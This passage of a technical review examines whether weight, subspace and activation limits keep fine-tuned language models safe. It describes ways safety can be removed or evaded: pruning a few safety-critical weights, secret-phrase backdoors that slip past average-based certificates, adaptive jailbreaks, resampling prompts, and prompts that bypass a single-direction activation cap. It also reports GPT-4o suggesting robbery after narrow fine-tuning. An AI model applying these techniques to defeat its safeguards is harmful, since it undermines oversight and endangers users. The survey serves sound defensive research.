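with probability at most β. With N = 1,000 and 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and the margin is 0.039. If δ = 0.2, the measured worst case must therefore be about 0.161 or less. In terms of accuracy, a box needs 83.9% in the worst case on the sample to guarantee 80% in general. With 10,000 examples the margin shrinks to 0.012.

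Applying the inequality once covers every model in the box, because the score measured for each example is already the worst any of those models could get.

This works only if the box was chosen independently of the sample. A search that tunes the box on the same 1,000 examples will extend it in directions that happen to work for those examples, and the measured worst case will look better than the true one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give the extreme case of a single test point. Every model in an enormous box may classify that point correctly, yet the box guarantees almost nothing about other inputs. They call for a held-out sample drawn at random from the task, but their pseudocode uses the same data for training and for the region search, and it shows no separate sample for the certificate. Certificates computed that way would hold for those examples but would not be proven for new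 inputs.

Saving several boxes also lowers the confidence that all their certificates hold. In the tests with language data, the search ran for 700 iterations and saved a box every 20 iterations, for a total of 35 boxes. To be 95% sure that all 35 certificates hold, a provider can divide β by 35. The margin then grows to 0.057, and the measured worst case must be 0.143 or less.

### Tests of certified updates

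Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran four sets of tests.

| Test | First task | Later tasks | Weights that the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | One pair of handwritten digits | Four more pairs | A whole network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer |
| Split-CIFAR10 | One pair of object types in photographs | Four more pairs | The classifier on top of a frozen image network, ResNet18 |
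| Hate speech | Comments from the Jigsaw dataset | Five other collections, one at a time | One linear layer on frozen text embeddings |
| Sentiment | English texts | Texts in other languages | One linear layer on frozen text embeddings |

On Split-MNIST, the certified method performed about as well as methods without guarantees at distinguishing all the digits seen so far. When the task was only to classify digits as odd or even, the certified method stayed more accurate on the first pair than the others did. All the methods lost accuracy in both settings as more pairs were added. Learning two pairs took a manageable 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

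The loss of usefulness was much larger. In the harder setting, a model confined to the plain box reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. Freezing some weights before the search, so that the box could grow along the others, raised this to 39% at best. Accuracy rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs, when the researchers used some data from the second pair to find and freeze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for that pair. A provider can't do this without knowing what customers will want to teach the model.

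On Split-CIFAR10, the method distinguished animals from vehicles more accurately than the alternatives across all the pairs. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved in practice.

The tests on text are the most relevant to language model safety. An embedding model turns each text into a fixed list of numbers, and a linear layer classifies the list as hateful or harmless, or as negative, neutral or positive. The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on the first task. With the updates confined to the box, accuracy on the new task was sometimes slightly lower than that of an uncertified baseline and sometimes equal or higher. But each baseline used a single embedding model (M2-BERT for hate speech and Voyage-3 for sentiment), while the certified runs used several, so the comparison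 doesn't separate the effect of the box from differences between embeddings.

With balanced accuracy, the sampling margin also depends on how many examples the rarer class has. If only 100 examples in the sample are hateful, the margin for that class alone is about 0.12.

A single linear layer is the easiest case for interval bounds. Each weight affects only one output, through only one path, so the range computed for any one example is exact. The bound becomes loose only when these ranges are averaged over examples, because the weights that are worst for one example are usually not the worst for another.

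None of the four tests certifies a model that generates text. One would have to carry the ranges through every layer of a transformer, where attention multiplies uncertain activations by one another, and repeat this for each token of an answer, since every token depends on the ones before it. One would then have to bound the result of the safety check on the answer.

### Nested boxes: InterContiNet

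An earlier paper on certified boxes, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), introduced InterContiNet, an algorithm that gives each new task a box inside the previous one. Training first finds the centre of the new box with the ordinary loss. It then takes the largest box around that centre that fits inside the old one, and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. The guarantees for earlier tasks still hold after later training because every later box lies inside the earlier ones. In one experiment, the first task ended at 95.3% accuracy and the fraction was set to 95%, so later training could not reduce accuracy on that task below about 90.5%.

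On Split-MNIST, InterContiNet averaged 98.9% accuracy when it was given the pair of digits to choose between, the best result among the methods that store no old data. When it had to choose among all ten digits, it reached 40.7%. Learning without Forgetting, a soft method that trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs, reached 49.4%, and most of the others stayed below 20%. On photographs, Learning without Forgetting reached 93.0% when the pair was given, and InterContiNet reached 72.6%.

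Wołczyk and colleagues compute their guarantees on the training data and make no correction for new inputs. Their method can't handle batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, because its statistics may later change by an amount that can't be bounded in advance. A box may also shrink to nothing after many tasks, though their model could still learn after 20. They acknowledge that a malicious dataset could in theory cause unlimited forgetting or leave no room to learn.

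Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues object that shrinking a box until it passes yields some valid region but not a large one. They also found the procedure unstable. Its boxes were prone to collapse in their own runs, and they note that its published settings include learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Their comparison favours their own method, but the two methods do differ in design. InterContiNet finds its boxes during its own training procedure, while their method can start from any finished model.

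To address the looseness of interval bounds, *InTAct* (2025) places the intervals on the activations instead of the weights. Its guarantee works layer by layer, so it doesn't have to propagate ranges through the whole network. Predictions stay the same as long as the activations stay within their recorded ranges.

### Estimating a safe region at every step

Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, study controllers for machines and don't compute a safe region in advance. They measure safety by running the controller and recording a number g(θ), which must stay at or below zero. They assume that g is smooth enough that, over a step of length s, it differs from its linear approximation by at most Ls²/2 for some constant L.

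The method keeps a short list of recently tried updates with the measured value of g for each. It looks for the combination of these updates that comes closest to the step training would otherwise take, while the smoothness assumption ensures that g ≤ 0. Suppose g is −0.5 now, a full step of length 1 would raise it to 0.3, and L is 0.4. For a fraction c of the step, a straight line predicts −0.5 + 0.8c, and the allowance for curvature adds 0.2(c + c²). The sum stays at or below zero up to about c = 0.46, so the method takes about 46% of the step. The difficulty of finding the best combination depends on the number of updates in the list and the number of safety measures, not on the number of weights.

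If the first controller is safe and every step satisfies this condition, all later controllers are safe too. The proof needs a correct L, but Cao and Borrelli estimate it from the steepest change seen so far. They admit this estimate is optimistic. They raise L when a step shows it to be too low, but by then the controller may already have broken the limit. They also check safety only on a grid of test situations.

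In one experiment, a network learned a curve that partly exceeded an allowed height of 1.4. It followed the curve below the limit and levelled off at 1.4, whereas a network trained with a soft penalty exceeded the limit. In another, the network imitated a malicious expert steering a simple moving object. It behaved more like the expert but still brought the object safely to rest from the states where the original safe controller could, including some where the expert failed. Both problems are tiny compared with training a language model, where each evaluation of g would mean running a full set of safety tests.

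### A bound for a model that generates text

Chen, Wei and colleagues do give a guarantee for a language model that writes answers. They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the noisy model has an average safety score p before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance d, the noisy model's score afterwards is at least

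Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds in every direction, including the worst one, and the depth of the network doesn't matter.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Wei and colleagues report a score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench with noise of σ = 0.003 added to the weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a combined distance of 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 0.61, and beyond about 0.004 it is below 0.5. These distances are much smaller than the effect of the noise, which moves the model's 7 billion weights by a combined distance of about 251. The common fine-tuning runs they measured all stayed within 251 of the original weights, but none stayed inside the guaranteed region. They call the guarantee loose and suggest training models to tolerate more noise, which would enlarge the region.

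*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) also bounds the loss of safety in terms of how far the weights may move. Its theorem assumes a limit on how fast safety can change near the aligned weights. Certifying a particular model this way would require proving that the limit holds for that model.

### What "for every dataset" covers

Unlike the uncertified methods, a certified box gives a guarantee against a customer who submits hostile training data. Even if the customer knows the box exactly and designs the data to defeat it, the clamped model's average score on the specified task is still δ or better, unless the sample was misleading, which has a small probability β.

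But the guarantee covers only an average, and an attacker can choose which requests the model fails on. Suppose φ is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, δ is 0.2, and 5% of the requests in the specification concern weapons. A model that answers every request about weapons and refuses all the others has a φ of 0.05, well below δ. The provider could set a separate limit for each subject, but each limit would need its own sample, and adding limits can only make the box smaller.

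The guarantee doesn't cover behaviour outside the specification. For example, a customer could train the model to comply whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, and the average wouldn't change if that phrase never occurs in the inputs that define the task. The guarantee also doesn't cover jailbreaks unlike the prompts in the specification, or kinds of harm that φ doesn't measure.

The certificate also assumes that someone applies the projection and that the uncertified parts of the model don't change. In the hate-speech tests, the guarantee would not cover a customer who could retrain the embedding model as well as the linear layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of an open model could release a certified region with the model and include it in the terms of use. Users who want to keep the model safe could then fine-tune it without testing it again, but anyone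 who has the weights can skip the projection.

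## Whether safety can be separated from the rest of a model

A limit on weights or activations has few drawbacks only if a developer can hold in place whatever makes the model safe and leave the rest free. Sceptics doubt that this separation is possible. Refusing a request for help with fraud requires a model to interpret the request, classify it as harmful and produce a sensible reply. Answering harmless requests requires much of the same ability. If both tasks use the same weights and activations, a limit that protects refusals will also restrict ordinary learning.

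### Safety-critical weights in Llama 2

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for weights that matter for refusals and for little else. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their main measure, the SNIP score, comes from research on shrinking networks. For a single weight w it is

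|w · ∂L/∂w|,

averaged over examples, where L is the model's loss on a given answer. The score estimates how much the loss would change if one set w to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, and so does a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 1.

Wei and colleagues computed the score once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions. In each row of each weight matrix, they selected the weights with the highest safety scores and dropped any that also ranked high for ordinary instructions. Setting the selected weights that were left, fewer than 3% of the total, to zero raised the attack success rate to close to 100%. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original model. When they instead zeroed all the top safety weights, including those that also ranked high for ordinary instructions, the model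 also stopped refusing, but accuracy fell to about 35%.

Guessing would score about 37.5% on these tests, because three of the six offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four. A model at 35% therefore does no better than guessing, and a model at 50% has lost nearly two fifths of its lead over guessing. Wei and colleagues separated safety from general ability more cleanly when they worked with directions in a layer's output instead of single weights. They took the six directions most important for refusals, subtracted whatever these shared with the 96 directions most important for ordinary text, and removed what was left. The model then complied with 71% of plain harmful requests, and with 97% when an adversarial string followed the request, while its accuracy stayed at 58%.

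Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights most important for safety gave limited protection when they fine-tuned a model on harmless general instructions. Ten examples raised the attack success rate to 53% with nothing frozen, and to 23% with the 67% of weights most important for safety frozen. With 100 examples, the rates were 94% and 89%.

Both findings can hold if refusals depend on the selected weights but other weights can cancel their effect. Suppose the model refuses when some internal score is above zero, and the safety-critical weights raise that score from 0 to 2. Deleting those weights ends the refusals. Freezing them preserves their contribution, but fine-tuning can still change other weights so that they subtract 3, which also ends the refusals. Wei and colleagues suspect that something like this happens, and that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism.

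Freezing has worked better for other groups. Li and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 in which freezing a safety region preserved safety, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments, freezing reduced unsafe answers but did not eliminate them. The outcome seems to depend on how the region was found and what the model is then trained on.

### Whether different datasets find the same region

A safety region that a developer can freeze should not depend on which harmful prompts were used to find it. Li and colleagues tested this with four published methods and ten datasets per method. For each model and method, they measured the overlap between the ten resulting regions as intersection over union, which is the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. Identical regions would score 1. They then removed from each region the components that the same method had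 marked as important for harmless instructions, and measured the overlap again.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a weight matrix | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights of a LoRA adapter | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |
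| SafeLayer | A run of consecutive layers | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |

Li and colleagues count SNIP and Wanda, two scores from the paper by Wei and colleagues, as one method. The 0.01 value came from Mistral-7B. SafeLayer works in two stages. Across ten datasets, some middle layers consistently started to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which is supposed to identify exactly which layers matter.

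They conclude that the methods find patterns specific to a dataset and that a stable safety region may not exist. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because the regions overlap far more than they would by chance. The lowest overlap for Llama-2-7B with SNIP, 0.29, came from regions that each contained the top 1% of weights. If ten sets of that size were drawn at random, a given weight would be in all ten with probability 0.01¹⁰, so the sets would be expected to share none of the model's 7 billion weights.

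The ten regions can also agree a lot and still have an overlap of 0.29, because the measure is strict when there are ten sets. Suppose each region has 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten and 20 in no other region. The intersection is 80 and the union is 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, so the overlap is 0.29. The score could be the same with as few as 31 weights in common, if almost every other weight appeared in nine of the ten regions.

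Random sets are an easy baseline to beat, though. The Wanda score multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its inputs, so large weights and weights with large inputs rank high on almost any text. Wanda had the highest overlaps, and they fell by about half once Li and colleagues removed the weights that also mattered for harmless instructions. The remaining overlap is still far above chance, but some of it may have little to do with judging harm. The safety examples for SNIP and Wanda ended in short refusals, so weights that help produce the words of a refusal would rank high every time.

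When Li and colleagues added datasets one at a time, the drop in overlap from the last one depended on which dataset it was. Nine of the ten came from one source and were nearly identical in meaning. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, adding one of these nine last reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, which made the regions appear to converge. When the tenth dataset, which differed slightly in meaning, was added last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more for harms with similar meanings (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). This may be because refusals draw on knowledge of the subject as well as on a common mechanism.

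Overlap also doesn't show whether two regions do the same thing. Two sets of weights with nothing in common could each be enough to control refusals, just as either of two switches in series can turn off a light. One could test this by removing the region identified with drug-related prompts and checking whether the model still refuses requests about weapons. Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and safety to later work. They present their results as evidence about how consistent the methods are, and they don't deny that the methods have worked in particular settings.

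### Subspaces of the alignment update

A stable mechanism might be spread over many weights but occupy only a few directions. Kim and colleagues' change of coordinates relies on this, and counting shared weights would not reveal it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

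They began with the alignment update. For each weight matrix they used a singular value decomposition, which breaks the update into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the update each accounts for. The k strongest directions form a candidate safety subspace. If the columns of U are these directions, then

P = UUᵀ

keeps the part of any new update Δ that lies in the subspace, and (I − P)Δ is the rest. They also built a second candidate from models that they had tuned on safe answers alone, in case the general alignment update mixed safety with other lessons.

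Next they fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, and kept only PΔ. They measured mathematical accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. For comparison, they repeated everything with directions picked at random from the alignment update's list, and with directions from a random matrix.

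The share of Δ's squared length that survived the projection grew in step with the number of directions, at the same rate for harmful and mathematical data and for all three kinds of subspace. If alignment had set aside a subspace for safety, harmful training should have shown up there more than mathematical training did. But for the same share of the update, the model learned more mathematics from the strongest alignment directions than from random ones, and also more harmful behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues take these to be directions in which any change has a large effect, whatever its purpose.

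A mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples is closer to what a provider might receive. Ponkshe and colleagues kept half of the directions, and each cell of the table gives the resulting GSM8K accuracy, followed by the harmfulness rating.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Strongest alignment directions kept | Random-matrix directions kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 55%, 1.80 | 52%, 1.68 | 60%, 2.16 |
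| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 | 73%, 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 | 81%, 1.96 |

Accuracy and harmfulness both rise as more of the update's effect is kept. Both are lowest in the original model and highest with the whole update, and random directions generally raise them less than the strongest alignment directions do. They don't rise in strict proportion. In the 7B model, the strongest directions raise harmfulness by 0.12 more than random ones on a five-point scale and bring no more accuracy, but that difference in harmfulness may be noise. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing the strongest alignment directions and keeping the rest, which worked no better than removing random directions. Accuracy fell faster, and harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

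A safety subspace could still lie elsewhere, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates with one another. Alignment increases safety and harmful fine-tuning reduces it, so their updates should share a safety subspace if one exists. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the largest overlap was between the mathematical and harmful updates. This comparison is weaker evidence than the projections, because the mathematical and harmful updates came from the same starting model and the same laboratory's training procedure, whereas the companies that released the models had produced the alignment updates with far more data. Similar training may make updates overlap regardless of the content they were trained on.

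### Overlapping activations can still be separable

Ponkshe and colleagues ran the same comparison on activations. They fed 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for harmful prompts and mathematics problems overlapped well above chance, and in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set. They conclude that harmful prompts do not occupy a distinct region of activation space.

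The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Suppose harmless prompts produce activations such as (3, −1), (5, −1) and (7, −1), and harmful ones produce (3, 1), (5, 1) and (7, 1). Both sets extend mainly along the first coordinate, so their main directions nearly coincide, but the sign of the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Wei and colleagues found this kind of separation in Llama-2-7B, where linear classifiers on more than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy.

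Harm can be detectable in an attention head's activations even if the model doesn't use that information to refuse. Wei and colleagues removed the heads that were best at distinguishing harmful from harmless instructions. At any given level of accuracy, this damaged safety less than removing the weights chosen with SNIP.

### Why some fine-tuning methods report almost no cost

The trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues describe is hard to reconcile with reports that Safe LoRA, AsFT and null-space fine-tuning cut unsafe answers several-fold with little or no loss of accuracy.

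Safe LoRA is the closest match, since it also projects a finished update onto the space of the alignment update, on the assumption that this part of the update is the safe part. But in experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues, that part made models more harmful than an equal share of random directions did. Safe LoRA may therefore work mostly by making the update smaller. On a task such as summarising dialogues, which a chat model can already do fairly well, a much smaller update may barely reduce measured performance.

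AsFT provides better evidence that direction matters, because reversing its penalty left harmfulness high. But harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment update when it is treated as one long vector, so penalising the perpendicular part restrains nearly all of a harmful update, while the reversed penalty, on the parallel part, restrains almost none of it. A fairer control would penalise movement outside a random direction at the same strength.

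Null-space fine-tuning is the hardest case to explain for sceptics who doubt that safety can be separated. Ponkshe and colleagues multiply the update by P from the left, which limits the directions in which a layer's output may change. GuardSpace multiplies from the right, which limits the inputs the adapter responds to. Harmful and harmless rank-one updates caᵀ could share the output direction c but differ in the input direction a. Nearly all of GuardSpace's protection on contaminated mathematics data came from its projection, which suggests that safety can be separated to some extent by input. The overlap of activations doesn't rule this out, as the small example shows.

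The methods also differ in timing. AsFT and GuardSpace apply their limits during training, so the optimiser can search for another way to learn the task. Ponkshe and colleagues remove part of the update after training, when the model has already learned both the mathematics and the harmful behaviour in whatever directions were easiest to learn.

### Measuring safety together with ability

Showing that a method has separated safety from ability requires measuring both in the same model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that fine-tuning researchers should choose their settings by performance on a task with checkable answers, as a practitioner would, and only then measure the resulting model's safety. Otherwise a method can look safe because it has prevented the model from learning.

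Their test of Safe LoRA shows how much this matters. They trained four models with a range of settings, and for Safe LoRA they picked either the most accurate or the safest result. The table gives accuracy, then the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 45.9%, 5.1% | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
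| Qwen-3-4B, GSM8K | 57.7%, 27.0% | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 26.1%, 9.4% | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% | 46.3%, 6.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 23.7%, 6.8% | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

In the first row, the safest version of Llama keeps only about a sixth of what it learned from fine-tuning, so a paper that reported only its 2.5% would be describing a model that had hardly been fine-tuned. The most accurate version loses less than one point of accuracy and still halves the harmful answers, which is about as good as the original Safe LoRA paper claimed. In the second row, Safe LoRA improves both numbers. In the third it lowers accuracy by eight points, and in the fourth it makes both accuracy and safety worse. One method on four small models thus shows nearly every possible relation between safety and ability. Because Vishnubhotla and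 colleagues selected the best of many runs, small differences in the table may not mean much.

The choice of safety test can also change the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, but less safe on BeaverTails requests with clearly harmful intent. Counting refusals gives different results from judging harm, because a model can answer a harmful question safely without refusing it. For the 1B model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

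### One direction, four behaviours

Limits on activations assume that a direction in activation space corresponds to a behaviour, and that distance along the direction measures how strong the behaviour is. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both assumptions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. In one well-known formulation, a larger component along a direction means more of the concept, and a sum of two directions means both concepts are present.

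Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one steering vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to the activations steered the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and each of the other three strengths steered it towards a different task. In another experiment, he learned two vectors that steered towards different tasks and whose sum steered towards a third task unrelated to either.

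This is a problem for thresholds. Suppose that, along some v, a component near 2 produces insults, 4 produces poetry, 6 produces false claims and 8 produces French. An upper limit of 5 stops the false claims and the French but allows the insults. An upper limit of 1 stops all four, including the poetry. A lower limit could be worse, since raising a component from 1 to 2 would produce insults. No single threshold separates the insults and false claims from the poetry, because the poetry lies between them. Hewitt's second experiment raises a similar doubt about applying two limits at once, which could in principle have an effect that neither has alone.

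Hewitt's vectors were trained to behave in this way, so they prove that such directions exist but not how common they are. Directions found with a difference of means, such as the Assistant Axis, might not behave this way. Hewitt anticipates this objection. He sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural than a vector learned by gradient descent, which he says steers better, and he invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" precisely. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but he rejects relying on linearity for safety without testing it.

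The objection is stronger for capping than for steering in general. A cap set at a percentile of ordinary activations moves the component to a value it often takes anyway, whereas steering can push it to values that never occurred in training. Strange behaviour seems more likely at those extremes. A provider can partly test this by raising a limit in small steps and checking whether behaviour changes smoothly, though the test covers only the prompts and layer used.

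In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into the features of a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. Either the vectors work through something other than the intended concept, or the autoencoder's features are a poor list of the model's concepts. In both cases, the name a researcher gives a vector is weak evidence of what else the vector does.

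### Side effects that the usual tests miss

If concepts are entangled, steering one should disturb others. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post by researchers who had studied the technique, reports that steering vectors tend to lower a model's general performance, often by a lot, and that many papers don't measure this drop or use methods that understate it. The post recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and checking how well the steered model still predicts high-quality text. *SteeringControl* (2025) also argues for evaluating alignment steering holistically.

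Steering can also change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used nine methods to find steering vectors. They applied the same vectors at the same strength while four open models answered questionnaires about risk and while the models performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. A developer who tested a limit by questionnaire could therefore wrongly conclude that it had made the model's decisions less risky.

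Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model's ability to write long answers. They need only one token or a comparison between supplied answers, whereas a written answer may need hundreds of tokens. Suppose a limit gives each token an independent 0.5% chance of making the answer go wrong. A one-token answer would then go wrong 0.5% of the time, but a 300-token answer would go wrong about 78% of the time (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰).

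The single-letter replies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found after multiple-choice training are an example. In Qwen-3-4B, that training raised accuracy on science questions from 78% to 87%, and the share of answers to safety prompts that Llama Guard classified as harmful rose from 27% to 49%. The model had partly lost the ability to hold a conversation, but the accuracy score alone would have suggested that it had improved, and the safety score alone that it had become dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, alongside any safety score.

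By this standard, the evidence on activation capping is better than most, since two of its four ability tests, on mathematics and on following instructions, require written answers. Wei and colleagues' evidence that utility survives is weaker, because all six of their utility tests offer a fixed set of answers.

### The case for separability

Some single directions do control broad changes in safety, even in a model much larger than those above, and this is the most direct reply to the sceptics. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in one narrow field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a "misaligned persona" direction that became more active in such models.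 Steering towards it increased the misalignment, and steering away reduced it. But the result is also an example of entanglement, because training on car advice would not have changed the model's advice on money if the two had been separate inside it.

Newer interpretability work gives some reason to expect cleaner structure in larger models. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that most neurons in modern language models represent one central concept. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron-level units had one main function. Other interpretability researchers were more cautious about how large an advance this was. The finding isn't about safety, and safety may not be separable from the rest of a model even if most neurons represent one concept. For example, a model could use a neuron that responds only to explosives both to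 refuse to help build a bomb and to answer a question about mining.

Another reply is that safety and ability are entangled, but that this doesn't matter much. A developer can restrict a model to a safe region without knowing which weights make it safe. A certified box, or a maximum distance from the original weights, only requires that every model inside passes the safety test, and such a region can exist even if every weight contributes to both safety and ability. Because of the entanglement, the region may leave too little room to learn, but some loss of ability can be acceptable. Under Safe LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B lost one point of accuracy and gave half as many harmful answers, which is a good tradeoff for many uses.

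### A result that would settle the matter

The dispute persists partly because neither side has run the comparison that would decide it. Defenders of a restriction usually compare it with unrestricted fine-tuning, but almost any restriction would be safer than that. They should instead compare it with restrictions chosen without using any information about safety: random directions, a uniformly smaller update, or stopping training early. Researchers can vary the strength of each and plot harmful answers against accuracy on the new task.

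If safety is separable, a limit built from safety data should give fewer harmful answers than the uninformed restrictions at every level of accuracy. This should also hold for kinds of harm absent from that data, for written answers as well as multiple choice, and for tasks where fine-tuning teaches the model something substantial. If both give the same rate of harmful answers at each level of accuracy, as they nearly do in the experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues, the limit is only a roundabout way of training less. The input-side methods are the best ones to test first, because they have the best results so far and the projections of Ponkshe and colleagues do not cover them.

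For activations, the equivalent comparison is a cap on a random direction that changes the activations by the same average amount. The researcher would also have to show that behaviour changes steadily in one direction as the limit tightens, without the jumps from one behaviour to another that Hewitt describes. For either weights or activations, a convincing result would need to come from models far larger than 13 billion parameters. The sceptics' evidence and most of the replies to it come from models below that size, and there are reasons to expect that scale could make safety either easier or harder to separate.

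## Whether activation limits hold against adversarial prompts

Safe and unsafe behaviour may differ clearly along some activation direction on ordinary prompts, but a user who wants a harmful answer can look for prompts that hide the difference. If the provider runs the model, the user can't switch off a cap or correction on the activations and has to get around it with text alone.

### Known jailbreaks and adaptive attacks

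Most papers on activation limits test them on a fixed list of jailbreaks, which somebody wrote or generated earlier. The result is an average over the list,

(s(x₁) + … + s(xₙ)) / n,

where s(x) is 1 if the prompt x produces a harmful answer and 0 if it doesn't. An adaptive attacker instead looks for new prompts with the defence in mind. What counts then is the largest value of s(x) over all the prompts this attacker can find with the available time and money. If a cap stops 990 of 1,000 listed jailbreaks, its average is an impressive 1%, but the attacker needs only one of the other ten, or a prompt that isn't on the list.

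If 30% of the jailbreak prompts on a fixed list still work, an adaptive attacker can do at least that well by copying the list. A success rate near zero is much less informative, because jailbreaks get onto such lists by working on some undefended model. Many depend on details of that model, so almost any change might break them, whether or not it makes the model safer.

Researchers who study image classifiers have long known this problem, because variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that work on language models has repeated the mistake. They adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

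Testing each prompt only once can also miss harmful answers, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time. One sample will probably be harmless, but an attacker who sends the prompt 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) therefore estimates the probability that the model reaches a harmful continuation, instead of recording whether one answer was harmful.

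### What a limit on a few directions leaves free

If a cap limits the activation h along only one direction v, h can still vary in thousands of other directions, so the cap protects the model only if harmful behaviour requires h to exceed the cap along v.

Let a be the component of h along v and b its component along some other direction, and suppose the provider caps a at 2. A known jailbreak produces a = 4 and b = 1. The cap reduces a to 2, and the model refuses. Two different models would behave this way. One gives harmful answers only when a is above 2, so the cap stops every jailbreak. The other gives them whenever a + b is above 4, so a prompt that produces a = 1.5 and b = 3 succeeds without reaching the cap. The provider can't determine which model it has by testing only jailbreaks like the known one, with a high a and a low b.

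Some measurements suggest that real models are often closer to the second case. Lu and colleagues found that all the directions along which personas vary explained, in total, only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat answers. These percentages don't measure how important the directions are, but they show how much activations can change while the persona stays the same.

In the conversation where Qwen played an insider-trading broker without a cap, ordinary how-to questions gradually brought its activations back into the Assistant's usual range. At that point Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in only half of its attempts, so being in the normal range on this axis did not ensure a refusal. The example isn't a direct test of capping, because Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer at a middle layer, while the cap acts on every token at later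 layers.

The direction that best represents refusal can also fail to show what a jailbreak changes. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) compares two ways of ranking ten features in Qwen3-8B to find those that a jailbreak had suppressed. Ranking them by how closely they aligned with the refusal direction put one suppressed feature in the top five, while the paper's own measure put four there. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the features selected by the paper's measure did point slightly towards refusal, so the problem varies between models.

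### Steering that keeps plain refusals but not robust ones

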